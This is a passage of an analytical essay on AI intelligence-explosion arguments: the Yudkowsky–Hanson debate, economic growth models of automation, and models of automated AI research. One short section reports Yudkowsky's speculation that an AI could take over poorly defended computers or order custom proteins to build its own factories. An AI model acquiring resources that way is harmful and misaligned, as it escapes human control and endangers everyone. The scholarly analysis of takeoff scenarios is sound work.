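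It also wouldn't settle what happens at a threshold. The first nuclear bomb depended on many small improvements, none of which produced an explosion alone, but together they took the yield from zero to about 20 kilotons. Small improvements can therefore have a sudden effect, which would help a single project if it made the last ones well before anyone else.

### Keeping improvements from rivals

Yudkowsky thought improvements would stay with the project that made them, even if nobody tried to hide them. In 2008, AI researchers were building systems on very different principles, and nobody could transfer what one program had learned to another. Two AIs that saw the same apple would store what they learned in different forms. Changes to one program's code would be just as hard to sell to a rival whose program worked differently. A leading project might also choose secrecy, as hedge funds do.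 Yudkowsky argued that if a discovery let its owner take over the world in five seconds, no buyer could offer enough to make it worth selling.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few that work. Once developers share a common design, improvements are easier to copy. He also argued that in earlier transitions, humans displaced their closest relatives almost completely, but the gains from farming were shared more widely, and the gains from industry more widely still. He attributed this trend to better ways of spreading innovations.

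By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved partly toward Hanson's position. Chess programs had improved faster after their developers began sharing code, and he found Hanson's argument about common designs reasonable. He still thought a local explosion more likely, mainly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh everything else.

In some cases, the outcome may also depend on what people decide to do. Yudkowsky described a middle ground in which one participant would dominate if everyone kept their technology secret, but nobody would if they shared it. Hanson warned that in such a case fear could cause the race people were afraid of. If each side believes the others want total victory, each has a reason to stop sharing. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged in this middle ground, but he expected one AI project to be able to take over even after a period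 of sharing.

Wide sharing among AIs wouldn't necessarily include people, because human brains can't copy a better algorithm the way programs can. Yudkowsky therefore also feared a global explosion, in which many AIs trade with one another and humans have nothing to offer. Hanson thought that property rights would probably survive in some form and that even a tiny share of such a rich economy would be plenty to live on.

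### Growing without trade

A company that keeps its methods to itself still has to buy inputs from others. Engelbart's team could improve its software, but not the chips or electricity it bought. Yudkowsky concluded that a project has to control as much as possible of the process that drives its growth.

An explosion can be possible for the world economy even if it is impossible for any one project in it. As an invented example, suppose that each improvement a project makes in AI leads on average to 1.2 further improvements across the whole economy, but that half of these happen outside the project, at chip makers, power companies and other laboratories. The economy's k is 1.2, so its growth feeds itself, but the project's own k is only 0.6. If the project cuts itself off, one improvement leads to a total of 2.5, counting the first, and then the process stops.

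Hanson had criticised what he called dreams of autarky, or self-sufficiency, as early as 1999. He wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but that groups that trade do too, and stay far ahead. In his 2014 reply, he added that a project that hides its innovations gives up the money it could have earned by selling them.

Yudkowsky thought an AI could get around this. It might take over poorly defended computers, or find a service so profitable that half the hardware it rented could pay for all of it. He guessed roughly that ten thousand times as much computing power might make an AI only ten times as fast at improving itself, but that would still cut fifty years of planned work to five. He thought a clever enough AI could order custom proteins from commercial laboratories by email and use them to build its own molecular factories. Hanson remarked that the AI would have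 to build an industry stronger than the rest of the world's after doing nothing more visible than ordering a few proteins.

The strongest part of Yudkowsky's answer is that a project could rent hardware with the income from a service, because this doesn't require isolation. A company can sell what its AI produces, spend the revenue on hardware, and keep secret the methods that made the AI better. But its customers also become more productive, and some of them may be rivals.

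### One mind or a whole society

The writer Magnus Vinding traces much of this disagreement to two meanings of "intelligence". It can mean an individual's cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, such as building a skyscraper or sending a spacecraft to the Moon. No individual, however clever, has the second ability alone, because it depends on tools, materials and knowledge spread across society.

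Vinding builds a model of progress on each meaning. In one, human thinking is the main limit on technology, so growth should explode once machines think better than we do. In the other, thinking is one constraint among many. People 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and mostly our tools and knowledge have changed since then. Tools have long helped us make new tools, so self-improvement is already under way across the economy. On this view, better AI continues this process, and growth needn't speed up much.

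Vinding prefers the second model, partly because world economic growth fell from over 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s while computers overtook people at more and more tasks. This is weak evidence, because population growth also slowed over those decades and the tasks were narrow ones, such as arithmetic, that don't enable a computer to do research.

Yudkowsky could accept that societies achieve more than individuals and still expect one mind to win. He pointed out that four chimpanzees don't equal one human, and that a thousand scientists who communicate in words may not equal one mind that has read all their papers and can connect them directly. Hanson expects machine workers to make growth explosive, but he thinks the ability to innovate is spread across society and will stay that way, so he fits neither of Vinding's models.

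### How the predictions have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when GPT-4 was among the newest language models, compares the debate's predictions with what had happened by then and finds Hanson slightly ahead.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before brain simulations? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
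| Can AIs easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements carry over between projects? | Rarely | Often | Hanson |
| What matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power | Hanson |
| How much does accumulated human knowledge matter? | Little | A great deal | Unclear |

Hanson was most clearly right in predicting that designs would converge. Most leading systems came to use one kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to transformers can help with language, speech and images. It is less certain who was right about whether systems would exchange learned content. One commenter objected that a language model can train on another's output but can't use its internal representations. According to a separate reply, developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything.

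Yudkowsky once estimated that a desktop computer, possibly even one from 1996, could run a roughly human-level mind. Progress after 2012 relied instead on enormous increases in computing power. Algorithms still mattered, and one commenter pointed to small models that seemed to match older ones about ten times their size.

Yudkowsky better predicted how soon AI would come and how general it would be. Hanson wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and AI has advanced far faster than that. Hanson was right that human knowledge would matter, since developers train language models on a large fraction of everything people have written. But he also expected a newcomer to struggle to compete with the world because it would first have to learn a vast amount of this knowledge. Language models absorb much of it in a single training run, so having to learn it is a weaker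 barrier than he thought.

None of these results directly tests the central claim, because Yudkowsky's explosion begins when an AI can do AI research well enough to drive its own progress, and the reviewer scored only earlier events. The record counts against his picture of a small team with a brilliant idea and a computer in a basement. It counts less against a local explosion that starts inside a very large company. If progress depends on computing power, few projects can afford to compete, and Hanson lists unequal resources first among the conditions that let one competitor pull ahead.

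## Full automation and bottlenecks in the standard growth models

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly from comparisons with reactors, chimpanzees and the spread of farming. Growth economists instead use mathematical models of the whole economy. In these models, the economy behaves very differently when machines can do everything than when they can do nearly everything. Economists disagree about growth largely because they disagree about how long it would take to get from nearly everything to everything.

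### Machines that build machines

When machines can replace workers in every job, output is the sum of what machines and people produce:

Y = AK + BL

Here A is the yearly output of a unit of capital and B that of a worker. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As capital accumulates, the workers' part becomes negligible and output becomes proportional to capital. If people invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of all machines wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

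g = sA − d

Under full automation, the size of the workforce no longer affects output, and returns to capital stop diminishing, so the millionth machine adds as much output as the first.

Growth then depends on saving and A. Suppose people invest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. If a machine produces 40 percent of its own value in a year, roughly today's ratio of output to capital, the economy grows at 3 percent, no faster than now. If a machine produces its full value in a year, the economy grows at 15 percent, and increasing investment to 35 percent of output raises growth to 30 percent. Full automation therefore lets investment sustain growth, but growth is explosive only if machines quickly produce output equal to their own value and people reinvest much of that output.

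Better machines also raise the growth rate. If A doubles from 1 to 2 while people still invest 20 percent of output, growth rises from 15 to 35 percent. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about savers, people wouldn't cut their saving fast enough to stop this acceleration.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked how cheap an AI worker must be for growth to exceed 30 percent without any technological progress. Hanson's earlier model got most of its speed from falling computer prices, but here prices stay constant. Investment pays for both AI workers and other capital, whose exponents are 0.7 and 0.3. The condition is

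cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. A computer of that speed cost about $15,000 at the time, so a saving rate of about 20 percent, which many countries have reached, would be enough. But if an AI worker cost $150,000, people would have to save their entire income. The result therefore depends on AI software being about as efficient as the brain.

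Land and natural resources could slow this growth, since investment can't produce more of them. Suppose their exponent in the production function is 1 − a, and the exponent on everything machines can supply is a. In the long run, output then grows at the rate of technological progress divided by 1 − a. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income below 5 percent. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.5 percent a year when a is one third, capital's share today, and by 20 percent when a is 0.95. Resources would matter more if other inputs couldn't replace them. But people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, so that limit may be far off.

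Full automation might not require machines to improve. Once somebody can build a machine that does all human work, at whatever price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. Trammell and Korinek conclude that an economy run by machines will probably arrive at some point, though their argument doesn't establish when.

### Automating research as well

The semi-endogenous equation for AI software can also describe technology in general. If A is now the level of technology, its growth rate is proportional to A^(−β) E^λ, where E is research effort. When machines do the research but people are still essential in production, E can grow in step with A, because output grows in step with A. As with software, progress then accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ is about a third of β for the US economy. With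 that estimate, automating research alone would have a small long-run effect. If population grows by 1 percent a year, technology would improve by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

There could still be a large temporary boost. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The world has about that many human researchers now, and the stock of chips has been doubling every ten months.

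Automating production as well creates a stronger feedback loop. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and more machines do more research. Suppose that output is

Y = A K^α

where α is again capital's exponent. If capital grows in step with output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at 0.95, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually leads to about 20 percent more capital. When research effort also grows with capital, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

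A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates without limit if this exponent is positive, so the condition is

λ/β > 1 − α

With Bloom's estimate of about one third for λ/β, capital's exponent α must exceed about two thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition and get a threshold of 0.68. α is well below that today, but full automation would raise it to 0.95 if natural resources account for the remaining 0.05. Without any fixed resource, α would be 1, and any positive λ would meet the condition.

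The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites the same research by Bloom as a reason to doubt explosive growth. US research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time just to keep growth steady. But the condition above already accounts for this decline, because β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Growth accelerates anyway because the number of machine researchers rises faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

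Limits that the equation leaves out are a more serious problem. Some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and adding researchers doesn't make the earlier ones finish sooner. If such delays cap the speed of research, automation can raise growth only up to that cap. Trammell and Korinek also suggest that inventors may need information that only real production and use can provide, in which case even a billion virtual researchers would have to wait for the economy to generate it. There is no reliable estimate of either limit, so the acceleration result depends on the assumption that researchers can keep working in parallel.

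### Why the last few tasks matter

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed a model in 2019 for the period before machines can do everything. Production consists of many tasks, such as designing a part, moving it and checking it. Machines can do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. In the version that Trammell and Korinek present, all tasks have equal weight and output is

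Y = (average of Y_i^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y_i is the amount of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is one or more, unlimited amounts of a single task make total output unlimited. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit total output.

At σ = 0.5, ρ equals −1, so total output is the reciprocal of the average of 1/Y_i across tasks. Suppose the output of every task starts at 1, which makes total output 1. If machines then become infinitely productive at 90 percent of the tasks while the output of the other 10 percent stays at 1, the average of 1/Y_i falls from 1 to 0.1, and total output rises only tenfold.

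The tenfold limit assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the workers who used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones and do them equally well, each remaining task gets ten times as much labour, and output can rise a hundredfold.

| Productivity of machines in 90 percent of tasks | Output if workers stay put | Output if freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the old level | 5.3 | 10 |
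| 100 times | 9.2 | 53 |
| Infinite | 10 | 100 |

Growth still ends at a ceiling in both columns unless people get better at the remaining tasks or machines take over more of them.

The model could also explain why 150 years of automation haven't made growth accelerate. If machines are plentiful and take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the effective productivity of labour grows by 2 percent a year at σ = 0.5. People concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth stays steady as long as some tasks are left. Once machines take over the last task, the full-automation equation applies and the economy no longer needs labour to grow.

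People could keep inventing new tasks for themselves, as they did with web development. Trammell and Korinek reply that humans have a finite set of abilities, so a machine with all of those abilities could also do any new task.

Growth also depends on where the remaining human tasks are. If machines can build more machines without human help, capital can grow quickly even while people remain essential for consumer services. In the special case where the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in consumer goods is exactly one, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of capital. If that fraction is one third, capital growth of 30 percent gives consumption growth of 10 percent. With a lower elasticity, consumption would run into the same bottleneck as before.

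### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used a task model to explain past US growth and then simulate future growth. They call the scarce tasks weak links. Their main value for σ is 0.3, which makes bottlenecks tighter than in the example above.

Computers provide some of the evidence for a low elasticity. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If the elasticity were above one, that share should have risen as computers became cheaper.

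Jones and Tonetti estimate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, because software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. Cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3 and more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

These estimates also hold all other inputs fixed. If the displaced cognitive workers, about half the labour force by income, could do the remaining human jobs equally well, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of about 20 percent. An accountant can't immediately work as an electrician, so the smaller figure may be closer to the short-run effect, but it understates what the economy could gain over a generation.

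Jones and Tonetti find that machines have historically improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth. They measured automation by asking an AI system, ChatGPT's Deep Research, to list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one. By this measure, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The results are sensitive to these judgments. If automation had proceeded at half the measured rate, the minimum difference between machine and human progress for the business sector as a whole would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

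Jones and Tonetti model a future in which automation speeds up research, which produces better machines and more automation. They then compare two rates of progress.

| | Machines improve as they have across US business | All machines improve as they have in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the near term | About 2% a year | More than 6% by 2030 |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
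| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

The numbers are preliminary. Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* gives 13 percent growth in 2040 as the paper's fastest case.

The slow case isn't permanently slow. In its main version, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and long-run growth is

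g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback between ideas and output. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1 percent, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year. At 0.97 it would be 32 percent, and at 1 no steady rate exists. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely, so the model can't show whether growth would eventually become explosive. Its better-supported result is that acceleration takes a long time to become visible if automation continues at its historical rate. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to 0.5 percent, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve.

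Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth may well accelerate, but that most weak links must disappear before the large gains arrive. Jones adds that weak links could bring dangers forward, since a chain fails when a single link breaks. For example, someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system long before AI makes the economy much larger. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises Jones's argument and adds that organisations and politics also change slowly.

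*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows that bottlenecks don't rule out a fast start. In its three scenarios, US growth is 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year by 2030. In the fastest, AI affects 30 percent of all tasks and more than doubles productivity in them. Output is then 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, even though σ is 0.5 and robots make no rapid progress. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, and its model leaves out the feedback that could make growth explode. The main difference from Jones and Tonetti's slow case is how quickly AI takes over tasks.

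### The case for growth above 30 percent

Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on AI restoring the old feedback loop between output, people and ideas. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They themselves put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about one half. They point to increasing returns from research and a rapidly growing AI workforce, and argue that automating many tasks within a few years could also produce a short burst of very fast growth.

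Bottlenecks don't rule out such a burst, because they limit how large the economy can get but don't directly limit how fast it gets there. A tenfold rise in output takes 30 years at 8 percent annual growth but only eight years at 33 percent, which counts as explosive while it lasts. In this case, the elasticity determines how large output can get, and the speed depends on how quickly businesses adopt the machines.

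Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a different objection to Jones and Tonetti. In their model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions. In reality, a task that holds back the whole economy becomes valuable, so inventors have a strong reason to work on it. Coey would also add digital workers as a separate input that investment can increase. Letting inventors target bottlenecks would change the model more, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely in any task where machines are cheaper. Digital workers would therefore speed up growth mainly if they could move into new tasks faster than past machines did. However, a high reward for solving a bottleneck doesn't guarantee that anyone can solve it.

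Bayesian Investor argues most directly that automation will raise growth quickly. Past machines each did a narrow job, so their record may be a poor guide to systems that can apply what they learn on one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for confused dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings and teaching kindergarten for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

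A low elasticity would still limit output if energy or land became the scarce input, so Bayesian Investor's further claim that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck goes too far. But the limit could be much higher, because investment can increase the number of power stations much faster than the number of people.

Jones, Tonetti and their critics therefore disagree mostly about when machines will be able to do the remaining human tasks. In their models, this date, or the rate of progress that determines it, is an assumption based on outside evidence. Past automation supports a slow transition, while the recent progress of general-purpose AI is a reason to expect a faster one. Economic statistics may not resolve this disagreement in time. Trammell and Korinek find no sign yet that growth is accelerating, but they point out that a growth explosion starting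 in automated research would give little warning in such data.

Governments could also slow growth through regulation. Erdil and Besiroglu take this obstacle seriously but doubt it could hold growth back for long without lasting cooperation between countries. Any country that allowed full automation would have a lot to gain, and AI becomes cheaper to train as hardware and algorithms improve.

### Price-takers and temporary monopolies

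None of these growth rates depends on the number of AI systems. Korinek and colleagues assume competitive markets. Jones and Tonetti use one representative firm that takes all prices as given. This firm stands in for many small firms and isn't a prediction that one company will produce everything.

Under full automation, an economy that reinvests more of its output than another keeps pulling ahead, because its returns never diminish. Size alone gives no advantage, since the growth rate in the equation g = sA − d doesn't depend on it. With A at 1 and d at 5 percent, a country that invests 40 percent of its output grows at 35 percent a year, while one that invests 20 percent grows at 15 percent. If they start out equal, the first is about five times as large after ten years. In the usual model with diminishing returns, its lead would eventually stop growing.

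Bottlenecks can reduce the share of income that goes to the owners of AI. In the example with σ at 0.5, customers initially spend 90 percent of their money on the tasks that machines will take over. If machines become 100 times as productive at those tasks and workers don't switch tasks, competition lowers prices so much that this share falls to about 8 percent. Most income then goes to whoever does the remaining tasks. But if one company alone controlled an essential task, it could raise its price and customers would spend more on the task in total, because with an elasticity below one they can't easily do without it. The task model can therefore leave AI companies with very little of the economy's income or a great deal, depending on how much competition they face.

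In Schumpeterian growth models, market power also determines how fast the economy grows. These models are named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as creative destruction. A company pays for research because a better product or process will give it a temporary monopoly, with extra profits that last until a rival invents something better.

For example, suppose an improvement costs $10 million to develop and earns $5 million a year while it remains the best. The developer needs to stay ahead for two years to break even. If rivals replace each improvement after one year, developers lose money and invest less until progress slows. AI that cut the cost to $1 million would shorten the necessary lead to about ten weeks, so cheaper research could still speed up growth. But as long as research costs something, improvements can't arrive infinitely fast, because nobody would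 earn enough from any of them. Trammell and Korinek therefore conclude that automated research has an ambiguous effect on growth in these models. In one example by Aghion and his co-authors, AI speeds up only one of two stages of innovation, which lowers growth by shortening the monopoly that rewards work on the other stage.

A permanent monopolist would face no rivals, but its innovations would replace its own products. If its current process earned $5 million a year and a better one would earn $6 million, the improvement would be worth only $1 million a year to the monopolist. A newcomer that used the better process to take over the whole market would gain $6 million a year for as long as it stayed ahead. One dominant AI company could therefore innovate more slowly than a series of temporary leaders, unless those leaders replaced one another too quickly to recover their costs.

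## The 2026 model of automated AI research

Jones and Tonetti's task model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task. In another model from 2026, Davidson and colleagues divide research into three fields that progress at different rates and speed one another up, a structure economists call an innovation network. With this model, Davidson and colleagues can calculate how much of the research AI must take over, and in which fields, before growth begins to accelerate on its own.

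### How the loops connect

The model has five main quantities. Software, S, is the quality of AI algorithms. Hardware quality, H, is how much computation a chip of a given cost can do. General technology, A, covers every other improvement in productivity, such as better crops and factories. Output, Y, is what the economy produces. People invest part of it in capital, K, which includes the chips.

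The supply of AI labour is software times hardware quality times the number of chips, so doubling any one doubles the supply. This labour does a fraction fS of the work in software research, fH in hardware research, fA in general research and fY in producing goods, and people do the rest.

To see how strong the loops are, suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1 percent while the number of people stays the same. Effort in software research then rises by fS percent. New ideas get harder to find as software improves, so for each 1 percent improvement, researchers need βS percent more effort to keep improving it at the same rate. The extra effort eventually improves software by fS/βS percent. In the same way, hardware quality rises by fH/βH percent.

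General technology improves by fA/βA percent. Output rises by 1/(1−α) times that, where α is capital's share of income, because a richer economy also builds more capital. When α is a third, output rises one and a half times as much as technology. AI workers also produce goods directly, which adds fY percent to output once capital has adjusted. The higher output then pays for more chips.

All four effects add to the supply of AI labour. If together they add more than the original 1 percent, each round of growth is larger than the one before. The condition is

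fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

The left side plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. Davidson and colleagues call growth that meets this condition "explosive", meaning superexponential. Such growth could still start well below 30 percent a year.

### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues set βS at 1 for software, βH at 0.2 for hardware quality and βA at 3.1 for general technology. With these values, keeping up the same percentage rate of progress takes twice as much research effort after software doubles, only 15 percent more after hardware quality doubles, and almost nine times as much after general technology doubles. The general technology value fits Bloom's estimate for the US economy. The hardware value fits the history of AI chips, since the price of computation halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative research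 spending between 2006 and 2022.

If workers receive around two thirds of income, the condition becomes roughly

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.5fA > 1

| Where AI takes over the same fraction f of the work | Left side | Automation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Production and all three research fields | 7.5f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | Borderline even at 100% |

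If software research is fully automated and nothing else is automated, the left side is exactly 1 and software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. A little automation elsewhere is enough to make that rate rise. If AI did 90 percent of software research, for example, it would need to do just over 2 percent of hardware research.

The low thresholds depend heavily on hardware. In the rough research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) suggest that human thinking might make up only 60 percent of what goes into chip research. Counting only that part would cut the hardware multiplier from five to three and raise the threshold for hardware alone to 33 percent. They then double the multiplier to about six, because better chips also allow more capable AI, and cut it to about four, because chip designers find the easiest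 improvements first. A multiplier of four would put the threshold at 25 percent. They lower the multiplier again, without giving a number, because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, and conclude only that the multiplier is comfortably above one.

Passing a threshold also does not guarantee fast acceleration. With 14 percent automation everywhere, the left side is only 1.05, and growth would accelerate very gradually. Davidson and colleagues therefore ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, output reaches infinity within six years. Software contributes 1 to the left side, hardware 0.25, and production and general research less than 0.1 together, for a total of about 1.3.

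The condition treats each f as fixed, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. With a lower elasticity, the tasks that only people can do become bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. So automation has to continue past the thresholds in the table to sustain the acceleration. An AI industry that automated 17 percent of software and hardware research and then stopped would probably see the acceleration fade.

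### Loops that one company could run

Davidson and colleagues model totals for the whole economy and draw no conclusion about whether one company could pull ahead. But the loops differ in how many other organisations they involve, which supports an inference about how local each loop is.

A company with its own models and computers can run the software loop internally. Its AI improves the algorithms, the company runs the better version on the same chips, and the process repeats. The company doesn't need outside suppliers for this or have to tell anyone what has changed. The hardware loop involves chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC and toolmakers such as ASML, and most of these firms sell to many customers. General research and production involve almost the whole economy.

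In their 2025 note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate how likely each loop is to accelerate on its own. They leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and split hardware into designing better chips and building more of them.

| Loop | Who takes part | Chance that it accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Possibly one company | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The semiconductor industry | About 65% |
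| Chip production | Factories, robots and suppliers of materials | About 80% |

They put the chance at 75 percent for software and chip technology together and at 90 percent for all three loops. These are rough judgments, but they suggest that the combinations of loops most likely to accelerate are the ones a company is least able to run alone, which weakens the case for a single winner.

The 2026 model supports the same conclusion. With 13 percent automation everywhere, hardware research supplies about two thirds of the feedback and software research about an eighth. Growth of this kind would probably be global, because better chips and higher incomes would also reach the leader's rivals. In the six-year simulation, software supplies about three quarters of the feedback, but the total exceeds 1 only because of feedback from outside the software loop.

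This division is imperfect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that output in such a model can also represent the revenue of a single AI firm. Better AI brings in revenue, which the firm spends on chips and data for its next model. While the firm is a modest buyer, its purchases have little effect on the price of chips, so it can expand its computing power much faster than the economy grows. But it still depends on suppliers, who can sell the same improved chips to its competitors.

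A purely internal loop would also make a head start of a few months a bigger advantage, because software would double faster. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects self-improving AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely for this reason. The most important question for locality is therefore whether the software loop can accelerate without outside help, which in the model depends on whether βS is below 1.

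### Returns to software research

A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence that one could happen. They measure returns by r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is 1/βS in the notation above, so the software loop accelerates if r is above 1.

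They illustrate this with an imaginary computer that has room for one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If each further doubling also takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the AI reaches infinite efficiency eight months after the start.

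More generally, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the results are as follows.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until software is about 1,000 times better | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | Never |
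| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

Progress could be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. If r were 0.7 and AI could already do all AI research, software would become about 30 times better in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as much as AI was gaining each year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

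The starting speed depends on how many AI researchers there are. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers that trained a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that within a few years the equivalent figure would be many millions. The first systems able to do the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people. But efficiency improvements would soon reduce the computation needed. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency, which was doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two.

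Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. For example, across algorithms of all kinds, typical efficiency on large problems rose by 28 percent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. More careful studies of single fields give lower values.

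| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

The image recognition study is closest to modern AI, and its range is 0.8 to 2.4. For language models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate of 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2.

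Eth and Davidson raise these figures because better training methods combine with other gains, such as better prompts and faster operation, and because software progress gives AI new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. They think each of these might double r, and they first estimate a range of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly.

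Each of these adjustments is a judgment, and any one of them could change the predicted outcome from a slowdown to an explosion or the reverse. The data also count researchers without measuring their quality. The central estimates mostly favour acceleration, but not by enough to predict it confidently.

### Scarce computing power for experiments

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed, most of the new researchers may have to wait for computing time.

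How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. If the two have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double effective research effort. With an elasticity above one, more thinking could make up for any shortage of experiments. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the relative prices of labour and computing, but in their paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they call the findings inconclusive.

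Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run far more tests of that size on the same chips. They could also learn from smaller tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. Automated researchers might also find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

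These replies are weaker if small experiments are a poor guide to large models, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence that they may be. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and about 2.5 a year for the largest. Some of the best new ideas may help only at larger scales than anyone has tried. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would run out of new scales to explore, and βS could rise.

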